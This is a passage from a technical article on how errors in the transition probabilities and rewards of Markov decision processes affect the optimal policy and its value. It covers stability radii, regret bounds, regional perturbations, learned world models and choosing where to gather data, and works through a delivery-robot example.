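If the agent can never return to s, F is zero everywhere, so the denominator is 1 and the value is linear, as for the bridge. For the road, a failed attempt immediately returns the robot to the start, so the denominator is 1 − 0.9(1 − q) and the value is 72q / (0.1 + 0.9q).

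*The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (Dadashi, Ali Taïga and colleagues, 2019) proves a closely related result for changes in the policy. If an agent mixes two actions in one state and acts as before everywhere else, the values of all states move along a straight line as the mixture changes, and no state's value rises while another's falls. The position on the line is a ratio of polynomials in the mixing weight. Mixing two actions also mixes their transition rows, so the same algebra applies to an error in one row. One of the paper's examples is a retry loop with value μ / (1 − γ(1 − μ)), which is the road's formula with μ in place of q and a reward of 1 in place of 72.

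The ratio makes the value a curve, but the edge of C is still flat when only one row changes. The value of any other state u is A(u) + F(u) v(s), so the row affects the whole model through the single number v(s). Every comparison between the policy and a one-step deviation is linear in v(s). Together they require v(s) to stay between a lower limit L and an upper limit U, although either may be missing. The upper limit exists because s may become so attractive that the agent should go there from states where it currently goes elsewhere. Setting v(s) = L in the equation above gives

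Σ x(s′) w_L(s′) = L

where w_L(s′) is the worth of landing in s′ when s itself is worth L. This is again a flat plane, and the planner can find its distance from the nominal row as before. The upper limit gives a second plane, and the radius is the distance to the nearer one.

For the bridge, L is 62.6, the value of always taking the road, and the nominal row is 2.19 above it. Moving probability from the gate to the ditch lowers the value by 72 per unit, so the radius is 2.19/72, or 0.030. If a storm can also send the robot back to the start, landing there is worth 56.3 at the point where the bridge and the road are equally good. Moving probability from the gate to the start then lowers the value by only 15.7 per unit, so the robot should keep using the bridge until an extra 14% of its crossings end at the start.

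### The 2008 search algorithm

Epshteyn and colleagues write that it is not obvious how to compute the radius exactly, and they approximate it by a search. Their method is a variant of Newton's method, which finds where a curve crosses zero by repeatedly following its tangent. They measure a policy by its average value over a distribution of starting states. For one row, the algorithm works as follows:

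1. Solve the nominal model to find the nominal optimal policy.
2. Compute the tangent to this policy's value at the nominal row, using the derivatives with respect to the row's probabilities.
3. Take a corner of the simplex as the first trial row.
4. Put the trial row into the model and solve it again to find the best policy there.
5. Compute the tangent to this new policy's value at the trial row.
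6. Find the rows at which the two tangents are equal, and take the one closest to the nominal row as the next trial row.
7. Repeat from step 4 until the best policy at the trial row is the nominal one.
8. Return the distance from the trial row to the nominal row.

The planner restarts the search from every corner and keeps the smallest distance. It then does the same for every other row in the model.

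The search for p starts at the corner p = 0, where the best policy is to take the road. The road's value is 62.6 for any p, and the bridge's value is 72p. They are equal at p = 0.870, so the search finds the edge in one step. At the other corner, p = 1, the bridge is still best, so there is no edge in that direction and the planner has to skip that starting point. The printed algorithm doesn't include this case.

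The search has guarantees for models without cycles, in which the agent can never return to a state it has left. Every policy's value is then linear in any single row, and the tangents are exact. Epshteyn and colleagues prove that the search reaches the edge of C in a finite number of steps from any starting row. If each row also has at most two successors, the search gets within ε of the edge after a number of steps of order

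log( M / (g ε (1 − γ)) )

Here M is the largest absolute value of any reward. Each rival policy has a largest difference in value from the nominal policy over all settings of the row, and g is the smallest of these differences that is greater than zero. Because of the logarithm, a thousand times more accuracy requires only a modest number of extra steps.

When a row has three or more successors, C can have several flat sides, and the search may end on one that isn't the nearest. The algorithm restarts from every corner for this reason, but it may still miss the nearest side and overestimate the radius. In any model without cycles, a planner can add intermediate states so that every row has two successors, but this splits one uncertain row into several.

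When the model has cycles, the values are nonlinear and the proofs no longer apply. The paper warns that Newton's method can then cycle or diverge, and that its variant of the method might too. The problem shrinks as the discount factor approaches zero, because distant rewards stop mattering and the values become nearly linear.

The search can also stop early with a wrong answer, as it does for q in the delivery example. At the corner q = 1, the road is the best policy, worth 72, and the tangent to its value is 64.8 + 7.2q. This equals the bridge's value of 64.8 only at q = 0, where the bridge is the best policy, so the search stops and returns a radius of 0.4, more than five times the true 0.074. The tangent at q = 1 is too flat because a robot that always gets through never needs a second attempt. The paper reports, without giving figures, that its estimates were very close to the true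 radii for rows with few successors, but the estimate here is far off even though the row has only two.

The distance that the search measures also depends on an arbitrary choice of reference successor. The search leaves out that successor's probability, which is 1 minus the sum of the others, and computes the Euclidean length of the change in the rest. If a probability of 0.1 moves between two successors, the length is 0.1 when one of them is the reference and about 0.14 when neither is. The total variation distance is 0.1 in both cases.

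### Ranking the probabilities in the delivery example

| Probability | Derivative of the bridge policy's value | Road becomes better at | Stability radius | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p (bridge holds) | 72 | p = 0.870 | 0.030 | 62.6 |
| q (road gets through) | 0 | q = 0.474 | 0.074 | 7.2 |
| m (delivery works) | 81 | never | infinite | 0 |

Ranked by value sensitivity, the order is m, p, q. Ranked by policy sensitivity it is p, q, m.

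These radii depend on which successors the modeller allows. Epshteyn and colleagues allow only successors that already have some probability in the nominal row. If a crossing could also destroy the robot, with the penalty of 1,000 used earlier, moving a probability of 0.002 from the gate to that outcome would make the road better, so the radius of the bridge's row would fall from 0.030 to 0.002. A large radius is reassuring only if the model includes every possible outcome.

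### A small radius and a small loss

The radius doesn't show how much reward the robot loses by following the nominal policy past the edge. This loss, the regret, is zero at the edge and grows beyond it. At p = 0.85 it is 1.4, about 2% of what the robot could earn. At p = 0.7 it is 12.2, and if the bridge never holds it is the full 62.6. However wrong the estimate of q is, the regret can't exceed 7.2, because even a road that always gets the robot through is worth only 72.

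Past the edge, regret grows at the rate at which the values of the two policies separate. For p, the rate is 72 per unit of probability. For q, it starts at 26 and falls to 7.2 as q approaches 1, because improving a road that already works most of the time adds less value. So an error of a given size past the edge causes more regret for p, which also has the smaller radius. A small radius doesn't always mean that errors cause large regret. If two bridges were almost identical, both could have tiny stability radii, but a small error would cause almost no regret.

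The regret is also related to the errors in the values of the two policies:

regret = (rival's true value − rival's nominal value) + (nominal policy's nominal value − its true value) − nominal lead

At p = 0.7, the planner estimates the road's value correctly but overestimates the bridge's by 14.4. The bridge's nominal lead was 2.2, so the regret is 14.4 − 2.2 = 12.2. If neither estimate is off by more than half of this lead, there is no regret.

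### Errors in several places at once

A row's radius holds only if all the other rows are correct. If p is 0.885 and q is 0.44, each is within its own radius, but the road is worth more than the bridge (63.9 against 63.7). If both may be wrong by the same amount, the bridge is certain to stay best only up to an error of 0.021, which is less than either radius.

Tan and Hartman (2011), in *Sensitivity analysis in Markov decision processes with uncertain reward parameters*, solve this problem exactly when the rewards are uncertain but the transition probabilities are known. Each reward must be a known constant plus known multiples of the uncertain parameters. A policy's discounted visits don't depend on these parameters, so its value is linear in them, and comparing it with each one-step deviation gives a linear inequality. The parameter values that satisfy all these inequalities form a convex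 set, so a policy that is optimal at two points is also optimal everywhere on the line segment between them.

One example is a shop that orders stock and sells it at $150 an item. Demand in each period is zero, one or two items with equal probability. The manager estimates that placing an order costs $40 and that running short costs $100. With these estimates, the best policy is to order up to three items whenever fewer than two are in stock. If the shortage cost is correct, this policy stays optimal when the order cost is up to 46% lower or 4% higher than estimated. If the order cost is correct, it stays optimal when the shortage cost is up to 3% lower than estimated, or higher by any amount.

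If both costs may be wrong at once, the policy is certain to stay optimal only for errors of up to 2%. Tan and Hartman take this idea of a joint tolerance from Wendell's work on linear programming. If the costs may also change from one period to the next, the tolerance falls to 1%. A constant error in the order cost affects both ordering now and ordering later, so part of its effect cancels out. When the cost can vary, it may be high now and low later, which favours waiting. Tan and Hartman prove that allowing such variation never increases the tolerance.

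All the narrow limits come from the decision whether to order when one item is left. Skipping that order once would lower the state's value of $858.50 by only $0.85, so a small change in a probability can make another policy better.

Tan and Hartman leave uncertain transition probabilities to future work. When only one row is uncertain, the set C has flat sides, as theirs does, but it doesn't always have them when several parts of the model change together. Al Marjani and Proutiere show this by varying two rewards and one transition probability in a model with two states and two actions. Repeating the first action is worth 2.51 in one version of the model and 1.02 in another, slightly more than the second action in both. Halfway between these versions, the first action is worth only 1.67, less than the average of 1.77, because its value is a ratio. The second action's value depends only on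 its reward, so it equals the average of its values in the two versions, and the second action is better there. A policy that is optimal at two extreme settings of the parameters may therefore not be optimal between them.

In *Exact sensitivity analysis of Markov reward processes via algebraic geometry*, Chan and Maaz (2024) analyze several uncertain parameters exactly in models with no actions to choose, such as those where a policy is already fixed. Analysts use such models to compare the costs and benefits of medical treatments, among other things. Chan and Maaz turn the question into a system of polynomial equations and inequalities, then apply cylindrical algebraic decomposition, which describes all the system's solutions. This technique is usually impractical with more than a few variables, but they show that the systems from these models have a special form that makes the analysis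 much easier.

### Loss bounds when every row may be wrong

In a large model, a planner may know only that no row is off by more than some total variation distance k. Mastin and Jaillet bound the regret for this case in *Loss Bounds for Uncertain Transition Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes*. They assume that the planner knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and some maximum R, and solves the estimated model exactly. The agent then follows the resulting policy without learning along the way. The transition probabilities and rewards may differ between steps.

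They split the regret into two parts. One is the difference between the true optimal value and the optimal value in the estimated model. The other is the difference between the value that the nominal policy has in the estimated model and the value it has in the true world. Both parts satisfy the same inequality, working backwards from the last step:

error now ≤ γ [ k · (largest possible value from the next step) + (1 − k) · (error at the next step) ]

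In the worst case, a share k of the probability is in a worthless state when it should be in the best possible one, or the other way round. The remaining 1 − k carries the later error back one step. Adding up the steps for an endless process with effective horizon H gives

regret ≤ 2R · H(H − 1)k / (1 + (H − 1)k)

Lobel and Parr's bound on value errors gives the same limit if we drop the nominal lead from the regret formula. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) uses this argument for a policy that is optimal in a simulator. It further divides the value error into the simulator's errors in predicting immediate results and its errors in predicting the next states.

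For a process with T steps and no discounting, Mastin and Jaillet's bound is

regret ≤ (2R / k) · [ (1 − k)^(T+1) − 1 + k(T + 1) ]

With k = 0.01 and a maximum reward of 1, the possible loss is about 1.07 for 10 steps and 74 for 100 steps. The largest possible total rewards are 11 and 101, because the final state can also bring a reward. Increasing the number of steps tenfold therefore raises the possible loss from about a tenth of the maximum total to almost three quarters.

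Mastin and Jaillet construct a case without discounting in which the regret comes arbitrarily close to this bound. The agent chooses between two paths at the start and makes no decisions afterwards. On the good path, every step has a chance k of reaching the best possible outcome, but the estimated model gives that chance to a worthless outcome instead. On the bad path, the errors are reversed. The two paths then look equally good in the estimated model, and a tiny immediate reward makes the planner choose the one that is worth almost nothing. This requires every row along both paths to be wrong by the full amount, in the direction that favours the bad path. Mastin and Jaillet say that such cases are unlikely in practice.

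In the delivery example, an error of 0.2 in p gives a bound of 1,286, while the regret is 12.2. The bound is larger partly because it allows for an error of that size in every row, and here only one row is wrong.

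## Ranking whole regions of a large model

A stability radius for one row assumes all the other rows are correct, while a bound that allows errors in every row is usually far too pessimistic. Large models need an intermediate approach based on regions. A region is a set of states or transitions that a planner perturbs together because they share one uncertain cause, such as the strength of a current or the grip on a type of ground.

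### Why single rows are too small

In a process that never ends, a policy's discounted visits add up to the effective horizon, however many states the model has. At γ = 0.9 the total is 10, so the average state in a model with 80,000 states gets about 0.0001 discounted visits. A row's derivative is proportional to its visits, so almost every row looks unimportant. If a modeller splits each state into four nearly identical copies, each copy's derivative is about a quarter of the original, even though the model still describes the same process.

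The problem is worse in continuous models. A boat on open water almost never returns to exactly the same position, so any single position has practically no visits. Epshteyn and colleagues write that the sensitivity of individual state-action pairs "no longer applies" in such models.

Rows in a large model are also rarely wrong one at a time. If the designer misjudged a current, all the rows for that stretch of water are wrong. Testing each row separately would show many tiny effects but miss the large combined one.

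### Forming regions

Epshteyn and colleagues group positions by their distance from the centre of a whirlpool, because the current depends on that distance. Badings and colleagues group them by terrain, so all squares with the same terrain share one slipping probability. Groups can also be based on a shared cause that has nothing to do with location.

*Optimal Sequential Decision-Making for Error Propagation Mitigation in Digital Twins* (Najafi and Mirzaei, 2026) models the upkeep of a digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside a physical system and uses its data. The twin is either working correctly or in one of three faulty states, and an operator can do nothing or choose one of five repairs. Each repair fixes the fault it targets with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Najafi and Mirzaei set these probabilities by engineering judgement, so all of them could be too optimistic. To see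 how much this would matter, they multiplied all the probabilities by a common factor, from 0.1 to 1.0, and solved the model again each time. The returns rose roughly in proportion to the factor, but the best action in every state stayed the same.

That result depends on the grouping. Two of the repairs for noisy sensors each work with probability 0.60, and the optimal policy uses the one with the slightly higher immediate reward. Multiplying all the probabilities in the group by a common factor keeps these two equal, and even a 90% fall in all of them doesn't change the policy. With the published numbers, however, lowering only the preferred repair's probability by about a quarter, from 0.60 to 0.44, makes the other repair better.

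### Effects that add up or cancel

Let θ measure the shared cause, and let u(s′ | s, a) be the rate at which each transition probability changes as θ increases. The region's derivative is the sum of the derivatives of its rows:

Σ d(s, a) · Σ u(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

The first sum runs over the rows in the region, and the second over the successors in each row. If ice makes both the bridge and the delivery at the gate less reliable by the same amount, the bridge policy loses value at a rate of 72 + 81 = 153.

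Contributions can also have opposite signs. When a boat crosses a whirlpool, the current pushes it one way as it enters and the opposite way as it leaves. If these effects cancel, the derivative for a ring-shaped region can be near zero even though the derivative for each half of the ring is large.

In the delivery example, suppose rain lowers p and q by the same amount. Because the road gets worse along with the bridge, the robot should keep using the bridge until both probabilities have fallen by 0.067, compared with 0.030 if only p falls. The road is better between 0.067 and 0.233. Beyond 0.233 the bridge is better again, because the robot so rarely gets through on the road that it needs too many attempts. The best policy can't switch back like this when only one row is uncertain, so when rows share a cause, a planner should check the whole plausible range instead of stopping at the first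 change of policy. Regret is at most 1.4 when both probabilities fall together, compared with 9.3 if p alone falls by 0.16.

The choice of regions can also change the ranking. Suppose the bridge has two spans, each of which holds with probability 0.949, so that both hold with probability 0.9. The derivative of the bridge policy's value is 68 for each span, less than the 81 for m. If both spans have the same wear, they share one probability, which has a derivative of 137 and ranks first. Part of this increase comes from the units, since a change of 0.01 in both spans changes p by about 0.019. To compare regions fairly, the planner should multiply each derivative by how far the cause could plausibly be from its estimate.

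Errors without a shared cause tend to largely cancel. Take 100 rows, each with a derivative of 1 and a typical error of 0.1. If every error is 0.1 in the same direction, the value changes by 10. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, the typical change is only 1. Grouping unrelated rows into one region therefore exaggerates their combined effect, while splitting up rows that share a cause hides how much they matter together.

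### Perturbing a region by simulation

Epshteyn and colleagues extended their 2008 search to models too large to solve exactly. In these models, the next state depends on the current state, the action and a random disturbance, such as a current that may run clockwise, counterclockwise or not at all. Each region has its own probability distribution over the disturbances. The search works as it does for a single row, except that each trial changes a region's distribution.

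The planner can no longer solve the model exactly, so for each trial distribution it runs a local policy search, which tries to improve a given policy with small changes. It estimates a policy's value by simulating the policy many times and averaging the discounted rewards. To estimate a derivative, it moves a small probability ε from a reference disturbance to another one in this region only, simulates the policy again and divides the change in value by ε. The search gives an estimated stability radius for each region, and regions with smaller radii rank higher.

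The result depends on the step size ε and the number of simulated runs, and Epshteyn and colleagues report neither. In the delivery example, a run of the bridge policy earns a discounted reward of 90 with probability 0.72 and nothing otherwise. With 10,000 runs before the shift and 10,000 after it, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.57, while the true difference at ε = 0.01 is only 0.72. Dividing by ε gives a derivative estimate of 72 with a standard error of 57, which is nearly useless. At ε = 0.1, the estimate's standard error falls to 5.7.

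A larger step creates a different error when the value is nonlinear in q. For the road policy, raising q by 0.1 gives an estimate of 28.5, below the true derivative of 34.0, even without simulation noise. Shifting q by 0.1 in both directions and dividing the difference between the two values by 0.2 gives 35.4, which is closer.

The planner can also reduce the noise by using the same random numbers in the runs before and after the shift. At ε = 0.01, the bridge then has the same outcome in both runs of 99% of the pairs, and the other 1% account for the whole difference. This cuts the standard error of the derivative for p from 57 to about 8 without extra runs. It works less well when a small shift sends the simulation down a completely different path.

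Policy search adds its own errors. It may miss the best policy because no small change to the starting policy leads to it. If two policies are almost equally good, noise can determine which one the search selects, and the estimated radius can then be far too small or too large.

### The sailing test

Epshteyn and colleagues tested this version on a simulated sailing boat that has to cross a whirlpool to reach a finish line. The agent controls the rudder and the sail. The whirlpool can speed the boat up or push it off course, so the best route depends on the current.

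The whirlpool was divided into ten concentric bands, and the current's strength was proportional to the distance from the centre. The expert's model gave each band a probability of 0.1 for a clockwise current, 0.1 for a counterclockwise current and 0.8 for no current. At each iteration, the agent ran local policy search from each of seven candidate policies, which took different routes, and kept the best result.

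Epshteyn and colleagues compared an agent that sampled the bands in order of sensitivity with one that sampled them in random order. They tested both in three true worlds, one where the current always ran clockwise, one where it always ran counterclockwise and one with no current. Sampling by sensitivity gave better policies in both worlds with a current and did about as well as random order in the world without one. The policy planned on the expert's model alone had a value too low to appear on the plots.

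They don't explain the tie in the world without a current. One likely reason is that the expert's model was already nearly right there, so the order in which the bands were corrected made less difference. The total variation distance between the model's distribution and the true one was 0.2 in each band, compared with 0.9 in the other two worlds.

The test gives the ranking modest support, because it has only ten regions and compares the ranking with random order, which is a weak baseline. Sampling the most visited bands first would have been a harder comparison, showing whether the policy search improves on a simple count of visits. The current also ran in the same direction in all ten bands of each true world, but the model treated the bands as independent. If the designer had modeled the direction as a single shared cause, one measurement in any band would have determined it for the whole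 whirlpool.

### Finding the most influential of thousands of parameters

Simulating each region separately takes a lot of computation when there are thousands of them. If the policy is fixed and the model is an explicit Markov chain, a method by Badings and colleagues can find the k parameters with the highest derivatives by solving one linear program, an optimization problem in which the objective and constraints are linear. A parameter can be one probability or a whole region's shared probability.

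Let b_i be the immediate effect of parameter i in each state, with the values of later states held fixed. The direct way to compute its derivative is to solve a linear system with b_i on the right-hand side, which means one system for every parameter. The linear program instead gives each parameter a weight z_i and chooses all the weights at once:

maximize Σ start(s) y(s)

subject to (I − P) y = Σ z_i b_i, with 0 ≤ z_i ≤ 1 and Σ z_i = k

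Here start(s) is the probability of starting in s, and y(s) is the weighted sum of the parameters' derivatives from that state. The weights must add up to k, and none can exceed 1. The largest total therefore comes from giving a weight of 1 to each of the k parameters with the highest derivatives and 0 to the rest. Requiring every weight to be 0 or 1 normally makes a problem much harder, but Badings and colleagues prove that allowing fractional weights doesn't change the best total.

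They timed the method on grid worlds with up to 10,000 terrain types. The table gives some of the run times in seconds.

| States | Parameters | All derivatives | Highest only | Ten highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 80,000 | 1,000 | 613 | 49 | 58 |
| 80,000 | 9,831 | 5,650 | 348 | 1,344 |
| 1,280,000 | 1,000 | 37,078 | 1,550 | 1,617 |

Badings and colleagues extrapolated the times for computing all derivatives from ten parameters, and some of these times are far above the one-hour limit they set for their runs. They also checked the highest derivatives by changing the parameter by 0.001 and recomputing the value, and found almost no difference.

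The speed-up is relative to solving one linear system per parameter. The method based on discounted visits already avoids this and needs only one extra system. At 80,000 states, each additional parameter adds about 0.6 seconds to the extrapolated total, so solving that one system should take far less time than the linear program. Badings and colleagues don't include the discounted-visits method in their comparison.

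"Highest" also means most positive. A parameter with a large negative derivative can matter just as much, but finding it requires a second program that minimizes the same objective.

The method ranks parameters by value sensitivity, not policy sensitivity, because the policy is fixed. For the bridge policy, it would again put m first and q last. Badings and colleagues leave models with a choice of actions to future work. Ranking the parameters by the difference between two policies' derivatives helps only with alternative policies the planner has already considered.

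### Regions that change the policy only together

Errors in two regions, like errors in two rows, can each leave the best policy unchanged on their own but change it together. In the delivery example, the bridge could be one region and the road another.

| True world | Bridge | Always road | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.9, q = 0.4 | 64.8 | 62.6 | bridge |
| p = 0.88, q = 0.4 | 63.4 | 62.6 | bridge |
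| p = 0.9, q = 0.45 | 64.8 | 64.2 | bridge |
| p = 0.88, q = 0.45 | 63.4 | 64.2 | road |

The bridge starts 2.19 ahead of the road. The error in p reduces this lead by 1.44 and the error in q by 1.55, so together they put the road ahead by 0.80. Perturbing one region at a time would miss this change, because neither error alone is large enough to put the road ahead.

Checking every combination is impossible in a large model. With 1,000 regions there are 499,500 pairs and over 166 million groups of three. For a given rival policy, a planner can instead estimate how much an error in each region could reduce the lead, which is roughly the derivative of the lead times the largest plausible error. The planner then adds up these amounts, starting with the largest. If the total for all regions is less than the lead, no combination should change the ranking of the two policies, as long as the derivatives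 are accurate over that range. If the total is greater, the regions with the largest amounts are the ones to examine together.

The planner has to do this separately for each rival. An error in one whirlpool band may favour a northern route, and an error in another may favour a southern one. Each error reduces the current policy's lead over a different rival, so adding them together would exaggerate the danger.

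With few parameters, a planner can map the boundary exactly. Chan and Maaz did this for a model in which a patient is healthy, sick or dead, to find when a treatment is cost-effective. Testing evenly spaced values of one parameter showed only that the result crossed the threshold between 0.7 and 0.8. Their algebraic method placed the crossing very close to 0.7. They also varied eight parameters at once and found combinations that made the treatment cost-effective. The boundary shows where a value crosses a threshold, not where the best policy changes.

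### The largest error a policy can tolerate

Sometimes a designer already has a policy and only needs to know how wrong the model can be before the policy's performance becomes unacceptable. Suppose a 10% fall in the value of the bridge policy is acceptable. Then p alone can fall by 0.09, or m alone by 0.08, but if both fall by the same amount, each can fall by only about 0.043.

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent doesn't see the state. It receives an observation, such as a sensor reading, with a probability that depends on the state. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, keep the transition probabilities fixed and let every observation probability change by up to δ. They then look for the largest δ at which a given policy's value can't fall by more than a chosen amount.

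Their search works because a larger δ allows every error that a smaller one does, so the worst-case value can't improve as δ grows. The algorithm starts with the range from 0 to 1 and tries the midpoint. It finds the worst observation probabilities within that distance and computes the policy's value under them. If the loss is acceptable, the search continues in the upper half of the range, and otherwise in the lower half. Twenty-four halvings find δ to within one ten-millionth, however many probabilities there are, although each worst-case calculation can be slow.

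The answer depends on whether the errors must stay the same over time. In one example, a rover measures the texture and grain size of sand to decide whether a short corridor is passable. Mistaking angular sand for smooth sand can send the rover into a trap at one point in its plan, but can keep it out of a trap at another point. These effects partly cancel if the sensor has the same error probability at both points, but if the error can depend on what has happened so far, it can be harmful at both. The largest δ that keeps the loss of value within 10% is 0.108 when the errors must stay the same and 0.101 when they can vary.

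Allowing the errors to vary gives a more pessimistic result, but one that is much easier to compute. The algorithm for this case took about 31 minutes on a problem whose Markov chain had 1.5 million states. The algorithm for fixed errors ran out of memory on a problem with only 14 states, because ten uncertain parameters affected the result and each appeared in several places.

Tolerances differ greatly between problems. In a standard test where the agent listens to work out which of two doors hides a tiger, a δ of 0.015 can reduce the policy's value by a quarter. In another, where a rover looks for valuable rocks, the same relative loss requires a δ of 0.71. Kraske and colleagues also compared two policies for inspecting parts, one designed for a machine that is 99% accurate and the other for one that is about 90% accurate. Each policy accepted about one faulty part in a hundred on the machine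 it was designed for, but the policy for the less accurate machine tolerated much more measurement error.

This tolerance is different from a stability radius. A policy can stop being optimal long before its value becomes unacceptable, or remain optimal while its value collapses because every alternative gets worse too. The search also produces only one number for the whole observation model, so to rank regions, a designer would have to repeat it with errors allowed in one region at a time. The search excludes observations that the nominal model treats as impossible, so the result doesn't cover sensor failures that produce them.

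### Regions in learned world models

A learned world model usually has no table of rows to perturb, so its regions have to be sets of situations. Its accuracy can vary greatly between them. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) describes a model of a team battle game in which players destroy each other's towers. On the training data, 71% of the tower falls the model predicted were correct, and it predicted about as many as occurred. On 100 real games played by the final policy, only 29% were correct, and the model predicted 1.79 times as many as occurred. The errors favoured the policy, as expected, since it had been trained to do well in the model.

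A model can therefore have a low average error on the training data and still be inaccurate in the regions that matter. The planner needs to know the model's error in the regions its own policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them and how much the outcome there affects the value. More generally, the survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) reports that accurate one-step predictions don't always lead to good control, and that a model's estimate of its own uncertainty can be wrong in regions with little data.

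*AnyGoal* (2026) examines models trained on recordings of experts. It keeps the state fixed, changes the action and measures how much the model's internal representation of the result changes. The representation changes less in regions where the experts almost always headed for a goal, probably because the model has learned what usually happens next and partly ignores the action. A planner that compares policies inside such a model could then wrongly treat the choice of action as unimportant there, because the model hasn't learned its effect.

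Derivatives taken through a learned model can be wrong even if its predictions are good. *BlinkMimic* (2026) gives the example of a model whose error is ε sin(z/ε²), where z is the model's input. The prediction is never off by more than ε, but its derivative can be off by 1/ε, which is 100 when ε = 0.01. Estimating the slope over a finite step averages out these rapid oscillations. For the same ε and a step of 0.1, the error in the estimated slope is at most 0.2. A very small step therefore isn't always the most accurate, even in a model without random noise.

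Predictions about larger changes can be wrong too. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tests whether world models can predict which changes to a scene make a robot's policy fail. In one task, where a robot arm has to adjust a bottle, turning the bottle from −60° to −80° lowered the policy's success rate in the reference environment from 100% to 0%. Four world models predicted a rise, and another predicted no change. A ranking based on any of those five would have marked this region as safe. The models also differed in which kinds of change they predicted poorly, so a model that correctly predicts the effect of moving an object may still be wrong about the effect of turning it.

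## Deciding where to gather more data

A ranking by sensitivity shows where an error would matter, but not where an error is likely. If the robot had crossed the bridge a million times, measuring p again would help little, even though p has the smallest stability radius in the delivery example. To choose the next measurement, a planner has to consider both how uncertain each estimate is and how sensitive the result is to it.

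### Five terrains with different amounts of data

On the five-terrain grid of Badings and colleagues, a vehicle that slips stays where it is for that step. The travel time is 25.51 steps under the estimated slipping probabilities and 21.62 under the true ones. The last column of the table shows how much one more sample of each terrain should change an upper bound on the travel time.

| Terrain | Estimated slipping probability | Samples | Derivative of travel time | Change in upper bound |
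|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 12 | 16.00 | −2.74 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 36 | 2.93 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 60 | 22.96 | −0.07 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 22 | 8.59 | −0.16 |

Terrain 4 has the largest derivative, but one more sample of terrain 1 lowers the bound about 40 times as much as one more sample of terrain 4. The bound uses the worse end of a confidence interval around each estimated probability. With N samples, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 90% confidence interval that extends about √(1.5/N) to each side of the estimate, which is 0.35 for terrain 1 and 0.16 for terrain 4. One more sample moves the end of the interval by 0.0147 for terrain 1 but only 0.0013 for terrain 4.

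That accounts for a factor of 11. The rest comes from the curvature of the travel time. With slipping probability v, a move takes 1/(1 − v) steps on average, and the published figures imply that the route makes four moves on terrain 1 and five on terrain 4. At the worse end of its interval, terrain 1 has a slipping probability of 0.85, which raises the derivative from 16 to 186. For terrain 4 the derivative rises only from 23 to 52. Multiplying 186 by 0.0147 gives the 2.74 in the table.

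Terrain 1 was also the right choice in hindsight. Its true slipping probability is 0.25, half the estimate, and this mistake accounts for 2.67 steps of the 3.89-step error in the predicted travel time.

A simpler rule is to multiply each derivative by the standard error of the estimate, √(v(1 − v)/N). This gives a typical error in travel time of 2.3 steps for terrain 1, 1.5 for terrain 4 and 0.9 for terrain 5. If the samples are planned in advance, the predicted travel time is most accurate when the number of samples of each terrain is proportional to its derivative times √(v(1 − v)). The 160 samples in the table would then be split into 51, 9, 0, 73 and 27 among terrains 1 to 5. Terrain 4 should get the most samples, but it already has nearly that many.

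### Tests with 100 and 1,053 uncertain probabilities

Badings and colleagues tested this way of choosing samples on two larger models, a grid world with 800 states and 100 terrain types and a drone model with 4,179 states and 1,053 parameters. Each parameter started with 100 samples. At every step, the learner chose one parameter, drew 25 more samples of it in the grid world or 250 in the drone model, and recomputed the upper bound.

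They compared four ways of choosing the parameter:

- the one whose next sample should lower the bound most, according to the derivative
- the one with the widest confidence interval
- all parameters equally often
- sampling according to expected visits times interval width

The bound approached the true value fastest when the learner used the derivative, both in the grid world (averaged over ten runs) and in the drone model (averaged over five).

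Two of the other three strategies are almost the same. One spreads the samples evenly, and the other always chooses the widest interval, which has much the same effect because the width of a Hoeffding interval depends only on the number of samples. The third, based on visits and interval width, is the more serious competitor. It accounts for uncertainty and for how often the vehicle uses a row, but not for how much the possible next states differ in value. Its slower progress suggests that this difference is worth computing.

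The derivative strategy had an advantage because the tests scored every strategy by the upper bound, and only this strategy chose its samples to lower that bound. The models also included no choice of actions, so the tests show how to predict a policy's value with little data, but not how to find a better policy.

Choosing the next parameter to sample takes little time compared with computing the bound. In a grid world with 20,000 states and 1,000 parameters, computing the bound took 340 seconds, and finding the best parameter took another 3.5 seconds. With 80,000 states, computing the bound took more than the hour allowed. The derivative doesn't exist everywhere. If two probabilities in an uncertain row are equally bad for the agent, a tiny change can switch the worst case from one to the other, which puts a kink in the bound. The method detects such cases because the linear equations for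 the derivative no longer have a unique solution.

### Testing the most sensitive actions first

The 2008 experiments by Epshteyn and colleagues did involve a choice of policy. They tested whether sampling state-action pairs in order of estimated stability radius leads to a good policy sooner. Besides the sailing boat, they used these problems, all with a discount factor of 0.9:

- driving an underpowered car up a mountain (231 states)
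- balancing a pole on a cart (5,832 states)
- crossing a 10 × 7 grid in a random wind
- delivering pizzas by car while avoiding potholes (4,769 states)
- two "drunkard's walks" on 10 × 10 grids with random rewards and penalties, where the agent often veers off diagonally

For each problem, the experimenters created 100 true worlds by randomly changing every transition row of the expert's model within a Euclidean distance of 0.6. In a row with two successors, this allows a probability to be wrong by up to 0.42. The agent tested one state-action pair at a time. It drew 10,000 samples of the pair in the true world, replaced the expert's probabilities for that pair with the observed frequencies, and solved the corrected model. The experimenters then measured the value of the resulting policy in the true world.

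In every problem, testing the most sensitive pairs first gave better policies than testing pairs in random order. The policy from the expert's uncorrected model did poorly. A Q-learning agent, which started without a model and learned the values of actions from experience, did badly at first and then improved, but rarely caught up with the agent that tested the sensitive pairs. In a second experiment, the rewards were wrong instead, by up to 70 in either direction, and testing the most sensitive pairs first again beat random order by a clear margin in all three problems.

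With 10,000 samples, the standard error of a probability is at most 0.005, so each test removed nearly all the error in one row. The experiments therefore show which rows to correct first, but not how to divide a limited number of samples. Testing 400 pairs, as in the longest runs, takes four million observations. All the rows also started out about equally uncertain, because each had been changed at random within the same distance. Under these conditions, an agent that ignores differences in uncertainty loses little. It could do much worse with a record like the one for the five terrains, where some estimates are based on five times as much data as others.

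### Most agents can't sample wherever they like

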